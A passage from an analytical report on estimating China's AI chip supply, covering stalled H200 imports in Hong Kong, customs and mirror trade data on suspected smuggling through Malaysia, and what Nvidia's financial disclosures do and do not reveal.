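Nearly all the official information comes from the American side. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that in the quarter ending 25 October the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. She said Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

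Two days later the US Congress published licence records. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says sellers had asked to export 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Tencent and its subsidiaries could receive 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Together that is about a quarter of the approved chips. The approved buyers also included the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

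These records are good evidence of what companies asked for and what Washington would allow. They do not show how many chips arrived, because the entries, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, are labeled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). They also do not show how Beijing would divide the chips.

The evidence about Beijing is weaker. The planning agency and the industry ministry did not answer Reuters' questions. The figure of 600,000 comes from two anonymous people, and the reported limit of 200,000 comes from a press report. It still seems fairly safe to attribute the delay mainly to Beijing, at least until Nvidia stopped shipping. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Kessler had been pressing staff to approve H200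 exports faster, sometimes over other departments' objections.

Nvidia's sales figure of $2.4 billion is a rough check on the anonymous reports. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, it equals about 96,000 H200s, which would fit deliveries of about 10,000 each to nearly all of the ten approved buyers. But at that price 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion, so Nvidia cannot have booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales to China that quarter. Kessler had also said that shipments before mid-July were trivial.

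The most likely explanation is that most of the chips still belonged to Nvidia. The Financial Times had reported in August that the company was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and these may be mostly the same chips. But Nvidia would then presumably have owed nearly $4 billion on chips it had not yet sold, because the export arrangement puts a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China. The figure of 600,000 could be too high.

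If Nvidia does own the chips, calling them a "stockpile" is misleading. Chinese buyers hoarded H20s and memory because they feared losing access. The H200s in Hong Kong would instead be unsold inventory that Nvidia could offer to customers in other countries.

### What the server price adds

One of Reuters' sources said sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still bans, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan.

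These are asking prices from a single source. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university procurement result from 21 October that lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Eight cards at that price would cost 3.5 million yuan. A complete server includes other expensive parts, but the comparison suggests that some buyers paid much less than the quoted price implies.

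Even a smaller rise would be evidence that H200s were scarce on the mainland. Reuters' sources said small quantities were entering through intermediaries. If hundreds of thousands had been secretly entering and reaching the market, the price should have fallen. Chips sent straight to a closed state programme would not have lowered the price, so it is better evidence about commercial supply than about supply to a secret programme.

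### Three million graphics cards

In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. That is five times the number of chips that were waiting in Hong Kong and more than twice the number Chinese companies ordered in the H20 rush, but these orders are much less relevant to a large training run than one would expect from their size.

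The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation card that Nvidia can sell to China under the US limits. *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, lists it with 84 gigabytes of GDDR7, a type of graphics memory, compared with 141 gigabytes of faster HBM on the H200. Nvidia's recent workstation cards also lack the fast direct links of its data-centre chips, so joining 100,000 of them for one training run would be slow and wasteful. A company could use many of them to serve smaller models, with each card or small group working separately.

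The RTX cards' computing speed is also limited. The October 2023 rule set a ceiling of 4,800 on the performance measure that BIS uses to rate chips, and an H100 scores about 15,800, so a card under that ceiling is worth at most 0.3 H100-equivalents. The table uses that maximum for the RTX cards.

| Reported quantity | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 600,000 |
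| H200s that Beijing might admit for training | Under 200,000 | Under 200,000 |
| H200s delivered, if ten companies have 10,000 each | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| RTX cards ordered by the three companies | 3 million | At most 900,000 |
| RTX cards they would get if Nvidia fills 5% to 10% of the order | 150,000 to 300,000 | At most 45,000 to 90,000 |

The last row uses Nvidia's warning to its partners, which *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) relays from Reuters. Chinese customers had ordered about 6 million cards in total, while HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia won't reach a worldwide capacity of 3 million until 2027. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) reported in November that Chinese companies expected to receive only tens of thousands by early 2027, around 1% of their orders.

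Shortages like this also inflate orders, because a company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to order ten times what it needs. The $35 billion may therefore overstate even the three companies' demand for inference.

Some of the demand is certainly real, because companies have already paid for similar products. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* relays a Financial Times report that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation chips, and that Chinese production of AI chips had doubled in 2026 without meeting demand. Companies that fill data centres with workstation cards would presumably have preferred H200s. Beijing was holding back the better chip during a real shortage, which hurt its own companies considerably.

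### Would a government in a hurry leave the chips there?

If Beijing were in a hurry, it would have even more reason to accept the H200s than the H20s it turned away. The chips in Hong Kong have about two thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 Ascend chips, and they run the Nvidia software that Chinese developers already use for training. Waiting also makes the chips less useful, because the largest training runs use more computing power each year.

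The usual explanation for the delay is that Beijing wants to depend less on American technology. If Chinese companies could buy as many H200s as they wanted, Huawei and its Chinese competitors would lose customers and some of the money they need to improve their own chips. Beijing's import limits protect their market directly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that American restrictions could also help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

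This is evidence against an all-out effort in 2026, but much weaker evidence against one planned for later. A government that expected Washington to cut off supplies again might give up a year of computing power to build an industry that no foreign state could stop. As with the H20, security fears or a supply of smuggled and rented chips could also explain the refusal.

The reported rule reserving H200s for training, however, suggests that Beijing ranks training first. Their large, fast memory makes H200s excellent for inference, and Chinese companies were desperate for inference capacity. Under the rule, China would give up some of that capacity to get better models.

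However, a government with no special programme could easily choose the same rule. Chinese chips are more competitive in inference than in training, so the rule admits foreign chips where domestic ones are weakest and protects domestic makers elsewhere. Many Chinese developers already divided their work this way. The rule may also be loose in practice, because a company that wants H200s has a strong incentive to say they are for training, and officials would struggle to check how the chips were used after installation.

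The two reports are consistent with each other. The small number of chips let in suggests that Beijing cares more about independence from American suppliers than about getting computing power quickly. The condition on their use suggests that, within this limited supply, it cares more about training than about serving customers. Holding the chips back is the better evidence because it means giving up computing power, which a government in a hurry would be unlikely to do.

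### Who gets the next approvals?

The effect of the rule depends heavily on how Beijing divides the chips. If it admitted 200,000 H200s and split them equally among the ten approved buyers, each buyer could perform about 7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. That is three or four times the estimate for training GPT-4 and within the range Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models. A single developer with all 200,000 could perform ten times as many, more than Grok 4's training took.

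| What to watch | If independence comes first | If Beijing is building one large training effort |
|---|---|---|
| H200s admitted | Small batches, mostly when Chinese chips run short | Most of the Hong Kong stock, within months |
| Recipients | Many companies, in similar amounts | One developer or state laboratory gets most of them |
| Destination | Each company's own data centres | One site, or a few with fast links between them |
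| As Huawei's output grows | Imports shrink | Imports continue, while Huawei's chips take over inference |

Beijing could also favour training without concentrating it, by approving chips for training at several competing developers. The deliveries so far look most like that, or like simple rationing. Several rivals have received about 10,000 chips each, which would be an odd way to begin a single national project, although these first batches are small and Beijing could change the shares later.

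The recipient's business matters as well as the number of chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance rent computing to other companies, so if one of them were approved to buy many chips, those chips could serve thousands of customers. The same approval for DeepSeek, which mainly develops models, would be stronger evidence of a large training run. Approvals for several companies to install their chips at the same site would also be a warning sign of such a run, even if each company's allocation looked ordinary.

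Nvidia's halt makes the next few months harder to interpret. If no more H200s enter China, the reason could be Beijing's refusal, Nvidia's decision or pressure from the US Congress. A rise in deliveries would be more informative, especially if Beijing released chips already in Hong Kong. Refusing the chips also does more harm to Chinese companies under the new American rule on rented computing, because they can no longer count on data centres abroad as a substitute. If Beijing still leaves the chips in Hong Kong as that capacity shrinks, there will be considerably stronger evidence that it puts independence first than there was in early November.

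## What can customs and trade records show?

Customs records are official and monthly, and they cover nearly every lawful border crossing, whereas much of the evidence about the H200s in Hong Kong is anonymous. But there is no HS code for AI accelerators. The chips travel under codes that also cover office servers, graphics cards and spare parts, so analysts have to estimate how much of the trade is AI hardware.

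### How an exporter declares a server

A company that exports a server declares a product code, a value and a destination. The first six digits of the code mean the same thing in nearly every country: 84 stands for machinery, 8471 for computers, and the next two digits for a narrower type. Countries may add their own digits after these, but only the first six can be compared between countries.

| Code | Rough scope | AI goods it may cover | What else it covers |
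|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers, desktop computers without screens |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Accelerator boards | Graphics cards for games, other add-on units |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Accelerator boards | Circuit boards, cases, spare parts |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare accelerator chips | Chips for phones, cars and appliances |

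The same accelerator can change customs codes on its way to a data centre. It starts as a bare chip, becomes a computer part or unit when a factory mounts it on a board, and ends up inside a processing unit. Nvidia puts its servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

Published studies use different codes. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a 2026 Federal Reserve note, adds up 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. The Federal Reserve warns that the sum may be too high, because the codes include other products, or too low, because some AI products fall under other codes. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data platform OEC, uses 8542.31 for chips and 8471.80 for servers. World imports in 2023 were $339 billion under OEC's two codes and about $249 billion under the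 Federal Reserve's three, if the note's figures are in billions of dollars, as their size suggests. The Federal Reserve's choice seems better for tracking accelerators, because OEC's leaves out any Nvidia server declared under 8471.50, and most of OEC's total consists of processors of every kind.

Even the better choice of codes is very broad. China and Hong Kong imported about $98 billion of goods under the three codes in 2024. The estimated $12 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold that year made up only about an eighth of the total.

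### From dollars to chips

Customs records usually include a quantity as well as a value. According to AI Analytics, an American import entry lists a ten-digit code, the country of origin, the port of entry, the declared value and the quantity. Dividing value by quantity gives an average price, which helps distinguish expensive machines from cheap ones under the same code.

Suppose a country imports 10,000 units under customs code 8471.50 for $500 million, an average of $50,000 each. If an ordinary server costs $10,000 and an AI server costs $400,000, about 1,030 of the units must be AI servers. These make up about a tenth of the units and four fifths of the value. At eight accelerators per AI server, the shipments contain about 8,200 accelerators. If ordinary servers cost $20,000 instead, the estimate falls to about 6,300 accelerators.

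Some countries also publish shipment weights, which allow a similar check using value per kilogram. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $400,000 it is worth about $3,000 a kilogram. A $1,000 laptop that weighs two kilograms in its box is worth $500 a kilogram. But a carton of ordinary server processors can be worth far more per kilogram than either, so a high value per kilogram rules out laptops but doesn't prove that the goods are accelerators.

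Once analysts have a value for the AI servers, they can estimate the number of chips:

accelerators = value of AI servers ÷ price per server × accelerators per server

The price of an accelerator is hard to determine, especially if it was smuggled. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes an appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each through a Malaysian broker, for $120 million. That is $400,000 per server, or $50,000 per accelerator including its share of the server. For H200 chips alone, IFP cites prices of about $27,000 when offered to China and $30,000 to $34,000 on the American online market. A billion dollars of imports could therefore represent 20,000 accelerators at $50,000 each or 37,000 at $27,000 each.

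### Did the H20 rush show up?

Nvidia's accounts give the value of the H20s it sold in early 2025, so that rush of sales is a useful test of customs data. According to the Federal Reserve, imports by China and Hong Kong under the three codes rose from $8.8 billion in February to $18.7 billion in March. They fell to $12.1 billion in April, when Washington began requiring licences, then rose slightly in May and fell to $9.6 billion in June.

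The timing of the increase fits the H20 rush well, but H20s can't account for all of it. Even if all the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold between late January and the licence requirement arrived in March, they would explain less than half of the $9.9 billion increase. Some of the rest may be the cost of the servers around the chips, and some may be goods counted twice, once on entering Hong Kong and again on entering the mainland. Ordinary computers probably contributed too, since world imports under the same codes rose by $17 billion that month. Attributing the whole increase to H20s at $12,000 each would give about 830,000 chips, more than twice as many as Nvidia had sold.

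### The same trade in two sets of records

Analysts look for hidden trade by comparing mirror data, the two countries' records of the same trade, but these records often differ for ordinary reasons. The table totals the Federal Reserve's monthly figures for trade between Taiwan and the United States, where neither side had much reason to hide AI hardware.

| Code | US record of imports from Taiwan, 2024 | Taiwan's record of exports to the US, 2024 |
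|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $15.9 billion | $15.9 billion |
| 8471.80 | $6.7 billion | $31.8 billion |
| 8473.30 | $25.0 billion | $6.8 billion |
| All three | $47.6 billion | $54.5 billion |

Taiwan's export records and US import records agree almost exactly under customs code 8471.50. Under 8471.80, however, Taiwan recorded $25 billion more than the United States did, while under 8473.30 the United States recorded more. This is probably because Taiwanese exporters declare an accelerator board as a computer unit (8471.80) and American importers declare the same board as a part (8473.30). Someone who compared only 8471.80 would wrongly conclude that $25 billion of hardware never reached the United States.

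Adding the codes together removes most of the discrepancy, but Taiwan's total is still 15% higher. Some of the remaining gap could come from goods at sea when the year ends, or from goods that American customs officers credit to another country of origin. Monthly figures are much less reliable than annual ones. In December 2023, Taiwan recorded $3.8 billion of these exports, while the United States recorded only $1.6 billion of imports.

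Two countries' records can also agree on a code one year and differ the next. In July 2025, the United States recorded $8.9 billion under code 8471.50 and Taiwan recorded $3.9 billion, although their totals across the three codes were within 3% of each other.

### Where the chips ended up

Epoch AI released an explorer in October 2026 that estimates each country's share of the world's AI chips. It combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, because customs records miss chips that never cross a border, such as an Ascend chip that Huawei makes and installs in China. An estimate like this also has to account for re-exports. Otherwise, a trading hub would appear to own every chip that passed through it.

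Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses this method to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Counting finished machines is another way to estimate the shares. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. The Federal Reserve's figures for July 2025, which also come from Epoch AI's data on known clusters, work out to 69% and 18%. The Federal Reserve estimates that such counts cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and treats the Chinese figure as a minimum because so little is public.

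The two methods thus put the American total at four to seven times China's. That is precise enough to compare the two countries' AI industries. But neither method breaks the totals down by owner, which is necessary to judge whether one Chinese developer could match the largest American training runs. Counting chips by location can also be misleading, because Chinese companies rent chips in other countries.

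### Malaysia's missing exports

A second Epoch AI study, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026), uses mirror data to look for smuggling. It compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between the two countries. For 2024 and 2025 together, China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

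China's record is higher than Malaysia's, as it should be if American chips are being smuggled out of Malaysia. The smuggler has to deceive Malaysian officials, who enforce the controls there. Chinese customs officers do not enforce American controls, so the importer has less reason to disguise the goods on arrival.

Tariff evasion tends to produce the opposite pattern, because the importer gains by declaring too little. Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026) reported that in 2025 China recorded $112 billion more in exports to the United States than American customs recorded arriving, and considered fraud among the reasons. That gap is 35 times as large as the Malaysian one but is no sign of chip smuggling, so a gap's size in dollars means little by itself.

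The Malaysian gap could have several innocent explanations. Import values often include freight and insurance, but those add only a few per cent to the price of a server, and China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. Some goods leave in one year and arrive in the next, but this effect largely cancels out over two years. Differences in product codes could matter more, as the Taiwanese case shows, if Malaysian exporters declared complete servers as parts. Comparing all computer goods, instead of servers alone, would help to settle whether they did.

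A better innocent explanation is that importing and exporting countries follow different rules for naming the other country. Importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going next. Suppose a Malaysian factory assembles a server and sells it to a distributor in Hong Kong, who sends it to Shenzhen. China may record an import from Malaysia, and Malaysia an export to Hong Kong, without anyone having lied. If this explains the gap, Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong and other hubs should be large enough to include the missing servers. Even then, some of those servers might hold controlled chips, since smugglers use the same hubs.

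These points make smuggling a likely explanation for much of the $3.2 billion gap, but not necessarily all of it. Some of China's recorded imports may also be ordinary servers that anyone is allowed to sell.

If the entire gap consisted of AI servers at the Malaysian broker's price, it would amount to 8,000 servers containing 64,000 H100s. At $27,000 a chip, it would amount to about 119,000 H100s, but that is too high because the price excludes the rest of the server. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, so the Malaysian gap would be between a tenth and a fifth of the total. The mirror data do not show how many owners the servers had, but a single owner with 64,000 H100s could do about 2.2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% of peak, a little less than half as many as Grok 4's training took.

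On 14 July 2025, partway through the period, Malaysia began requiring anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips to get a permit and notify the government at least 30 days ahead, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). This change provides another way to test what caused the gap. If smugglers caused it and the rule deterred them, China's recorded imports from Malaysia should have dropped soon afterwards, with little change in Malaysia's recorded exports. If the gap came from differences in how the two countries record origins and destinations, it should have continued in proportion to the trade.

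A drop would still not show that fewer chips were reaching China, because smugglers could have moved to another country or begun to disguise the goods at both ends. The rule also did not end the attempts, since Malaysian officers were still intercepting AI servers in October 2026.

### The surge from Taiwan

Many of the servers in Malaysia come from Taiwan. Taiwan's export figures caused alarm in April 2025, when the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out a steep rise in shipments to Malaysia under codes that may include AI chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March, up 366% from $402 million a year earlier. In March 2023 the figure was $3.4 million.

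Taiwan's public tool gives only the four-digit heading, so these totals mix laptops with AI servers. Much of the surge may have consisted of separate accelerator boards. Heim singled out 8471.8, the group in which Taiwanese exporters also seem to declare the boards they send to the United States. Tom's Hardware assumed instead that separate accelerators would appear under 8473, the heading for parts, where exports were only $61 million. If all of the surge was AI hardware, $1.87 billion would buy about 37,000 accelerators in complete servers at $400,000 per server, or about 62,000 as boards at $30,000 per board.

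Malaysia had obvious uses for this hardware. The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that the country had attracted more than $25 billion of data-centre investment in 18 months. That averages about $1.4 billion a month, although the total presumably includes land, buildings and power supplies as well as servers.

Heim suggested two other ordinary explanations. Buyers could have been rushing to beat the US AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted chip sales to most of the world from 15 May. Washington withdrew the rule shortly before that date. Alternatively, companies could have been processing the goods in Malaysia before sending them elsewhere.

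Tom's Hardware was more suspicious, suggesting that Chinese companies might be using Malaysia to store restricted hardware. It noted that the exports had begun to soar in December 2023, soon after the United States tightened its controls on China. It also noted that Chinese clients were reportedly the main customers of Malaysian cloud data centres. If so, the chips could legally stay in Malaysia and still add to the computing power that Chinese developers use.

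Most of the hardware probably stayed in Malaysia or went to other countries rather than straight on to China, unless smugglers also hid most of their goods from Chinese customs. China's recorded server imports from Malaysia averaged about $160 million a month in 2024 and 2025, less than a tenth of what Taiwan sent to Malaysia in March 2025. The surge is therefore good evidence that Malaysia was gaining computing power but weak evidence of diversion.

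### Shipments with names on them

Some commercial databases list individual shipments, with the sender, the receiver and a description of the goods. Unlike national totals, these records can connect a particular chip to a particular buyer.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used customs and trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. An earlier investigation by AEOW/INPACT (2025) found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, on their way to two Chinese companies. One route ran from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to a Vietnamese company, then to Suzhou in eastern China.

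The shipments in the C4ADS study were small. They were worth $268,000 on average, less than the Malaysian broker's price for one H100 server, and all 50 together equal about 0.4% of the gap that Juniewicz found. According to press reports cited by C4ADS, a single Singapore company, Megaspeed, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia products, more than 300 times the total for the 50 shipments.

C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. More searching may not make the sample representative, because an exporter who writes "H100" on a declaration is either careless or confident that nobody will check, and a well-organised buyer would avoid both kinds of exporter. Records that name the chips can therefore prove that a route exists, but they are a poor guide to how many chips move along it.

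Customs and trade records could still help spot a concentrated training effort. Ten large shipments to one address would suggest a single project, rather than the broader market suggested by fifty shipments to fifty small resellers. Neither study found anything on the scale of a large training cluster. At $30,000 a chip, everything C4ADS traced would amount to about 450 accelerators.

### False descriptions and onward journeys

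Malaysian officers found more direct evidence by opening shipments. In June 2026, they discovered 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The shipper had declared them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit destination. In October, officers at the same airport found 30 more servers, declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of AI chips* (2026). Officials linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June.

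The wording of a false declaration affects what an analyst can find later. Servers declared as "computer components" would probably fall under 8473.30, which is the wrong code but is still included in the Federal Reserve's total. Servers declared as "electric components" would probably fall under a different chapter of the HS and be missing from every count of computers.

The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, very close to the broker's price for eight H100s. The June servers were worth about $179,000 each at the same exchange rate. They may have held fewer or older chips, or officials may have valued the two shipments differently. Together the 102 servers were worth about $25 million, less than 1% of the gap in the mirror data. The seizures confirm that smugglers use false descriptions, but they don't show how many such shipments get through. In both cases, officials said only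 that the destination was another Asian country.

A truthful declaration can mislead just as badly if the goods are later moved to another country. On 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped to Malaysia a server with banned Nvidia chips that was found in Shanghai, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Loan documents provided the evidence that the equipment had reached China. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) describes Chinese filings that list a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as security for a $14 million loan and place another server at the same site. Gigabyte's racks had left under an export licence, so the official record of the shipment to Malaysia could have been complete and accurate.

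Re-exports can also make China's chip supply look larger than it is. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified Chinese companies that offer restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers from warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one said it got them in Malaysia. If these offers are genuine, some of the chips reaching Hong Kong never enter a Chinese data centre.

### How late the figures arrive

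Raw monthly trade figures can appear about two weeks after the month ends. Heim was discussing Taiwan's March exports by 15 April 2025, early enough for a government to ask Malaysia what was happening. But those figures didn't distinguish between products within the tariff heading, and there was no matching import record to check them against.

More careful work takes far longer. The Federal Reserve's note, published in February 2026, used data that ended in July 2025. International databases add complications because they have to fit national records into a common format. According to World Trade Atlas, they place Taiwan, the most important exporter of AI servers, in a group called "Other Asia" and may list transit hubs as the source of goods made elsewhere. Statistical offices may also merge or withhold figures that would expose a single company's business. This is a particular problem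 for AI hardware because a few companies do most of the trade, and analysts most want to find a sudden large purchase by one of them.

Juniewicz published the Malaysian comparison almost nine months after the period it covers ended. By then, a buyer who received servers in early 2024 could have been training models on them for more than two years.

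## What can chipmakers' and buyers' disclosures show?

Unlike customs records, chipmakers' accounts separate AI hardware from ordinary computers and appear quickly. Nvidia published results for the quarter ending 25 October 2026 23 days later, according to Open Magazine's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles To $115.8 Billion In Q3* (2026). American law requires listed companies, whose shares the public can buy, to publish accounts every quarter, and it punishes false ones. But the rules serve investors, who want to know how much a company earns and from what kind of product, and have little interest in which building the chips end up in.

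### What Nvidia reports and leaves out

The table shows five items from the quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed in August.

| Item | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong, May to July | $7.9 billion | What they bought and where they used it |
| Large customers, May to July | One with 16% of revenue | Its name |
| Inventory in late July | $31.6 billion | Which chips, and in which country |
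| Commitments to buy supplies and factory capacity | $279 billion | Who will buy the finished products |
| Charge for unwanted H200s, February to July | $0.4 billion | How many chips |

Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, account for less than about $0.9 billion of the $7.9 billion. Nvidia reported that Hopper chips for China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, which works out to fewer than 36,000 chips at $25,000 each, compared with the roughly 315,000 H200s that the full $7.9 billion would buy. The other $7 billion is hard to explain. It nearly equals Nvidia's worldwide revenue from PCs, workstations and similar products, and China can't have bought almost all of those. Some of it may be workstation cards for data centres, or parts that Chinese manufacturers put into machines they sold abroad.

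American accounting rules require a company to disclose when a customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but the company does not have to name the customer. For Nvidia, 10% of a quarter's revenue is now about $11.6 billion. A customer could buy 460,000 H200s in three months, enough for a training run about three times the size of Grok 4's, without reaching that threshold. Most of Nvidia's large direct customers are distributors, server makers or cloud companies, so even a named customer might not be the final user of the chips.

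Purchase commitments are the most forward-looking disclosure. Nvidia's rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, mostly for memory and manufacturing, and to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These commitments are good evidence that the world's supply of AI chips will keep growing, but they don't show China's share.

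Write-downs can be more revealing, because a company has to explain why it may be unable to sell something. Nvidia's charge for the H20 let outsiders check the reported orders for that chip. Its $0.4 billion charge for the H200 offers a similar clue about the chips waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs, so a chip it sells for $25,000 costs roughly $6,000 to make. At that cost, the charge would cover about 65,000 chips. Press reports put the unsold H200s at 500,000 to 600,000. If those reports are right and the chips belonged to Nvidia, it must have expected to sell most of them somewhere.

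### Singapore's vanishing billions

Until late 2025, Nvidia reported its revenue by where it billed the customer. Wccftech reported that Singapore accounted for 22% of revenue in the quarter to July 2025, or about $10 billion, far more than a city of six million people could use. Nvidia said this was because customers used Singapore for "centralized invoicing". A company's Singapore office can pay for all its chips while the chips are delivered to data centres in several other countries.

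Nvidia then began reporting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and revised its earlier figures to match. The table compares the two methods for the financial year ending in January 2025. The original figures come from Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* and the revised ones from Nvidia's *Segment Information*.

| Region | By billing location, $ billion | By headquarters, $ billion |
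|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Included in "other" |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |

So most of Singapore's revenue came from companies based elsewhere, above all in the United States. But the revision also added almost $8 billion to China's total. For the quarter of the H20 rush, it raised China's revenue from $5.5 billion to $9.7 billion. The original figures for China left out much of what Chinese companies were buying through offices abroad.

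The new method also fails to show where some of the hardware's final users are. Nvidia estimates that American and European end customers accounted for 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese companies in the year to January 2026. Those companies, many of which build servers for others, paid Nvidia $42 billion in total, so Nvidia did not give a location for the final users of up to $10 billion of hardware. Some of those users are presumably in Taiwan. A company like Megaspeed, a cloud provider with headquarters in Singapore and customers in China, counts as Singaporean under either method.

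### From revenue to chips

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Nvidia's revenue. It starts with revenue from "compute", which excludes networking equipment, and subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services. It then uses executives' remarks to investors to split the rest among types of chip, and divides each type's revenue by an estimated price.

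The table applies a simplified version to the year ending in January 2025, when compute revenue was $102.3 billion, about $99 billion of it from hardware.

| Chip | Revenue | Basis for the revenue | Price | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | Nvidia's statement | $37,000 | 300,000 |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | 13% of hardware revenue | $12,200 | 1.1 million |
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | The remainder | $28,200 | 2.7 million |

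Price is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI's price range for the H100 and H200 that year is $25,000 to $32,000, which would give 2.4 million to 3 million chips. Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers, and an eight-chip server costs about 38% more than its chips. Large customers also get undisclosed discounts.

The method can be tested against figures from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, not counting China. (He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, which was 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which was 15% too low. Its total was within about 2% of Huang's.

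This is a good result, but the Hopper part is not a fully independent test because Epoch AI took Huang's disclosure into account when it set its Hopper prices, so the Blackwell error is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy. Huang's numbers also left out China, so they do not test the China estimate, which matters most here. The best check on that estimate is the H20 figure. The table's 1.1 million is close to analysts' separate estimate of about a million shipped in 2024.

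Nvidia has since made the calculation harder, because its 2026 revenue tables divide data-centre sales by type of customer instead of into compute and networking. Networking grew from 11% to 16% of data-centre revenue in the last year for which the annual report shows the split, so a guess at its current share could easily be off by several percentage points.

Cambricon, a listed Chinese chipmaker, states in its annual report how many units it made and sold, but only as a total across all its products. Huawei is unlisted, and Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for figures on Huawei's Ascend sales. The memory and packaging calculations described earlier therefore matter more for Huawei than its accounts do.

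### Dividing the chips among owners

Chip sales figures have to be broken down by buyer to show who might carry out a large training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) does this using companies' accounts and capital spending, analysts' estimates, and Epoch's own study of the largest data centres. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. The five largest American cloud and internet companies owned more than 70%, and Google alone had about 25%, or around 5 million H100-equivalents.

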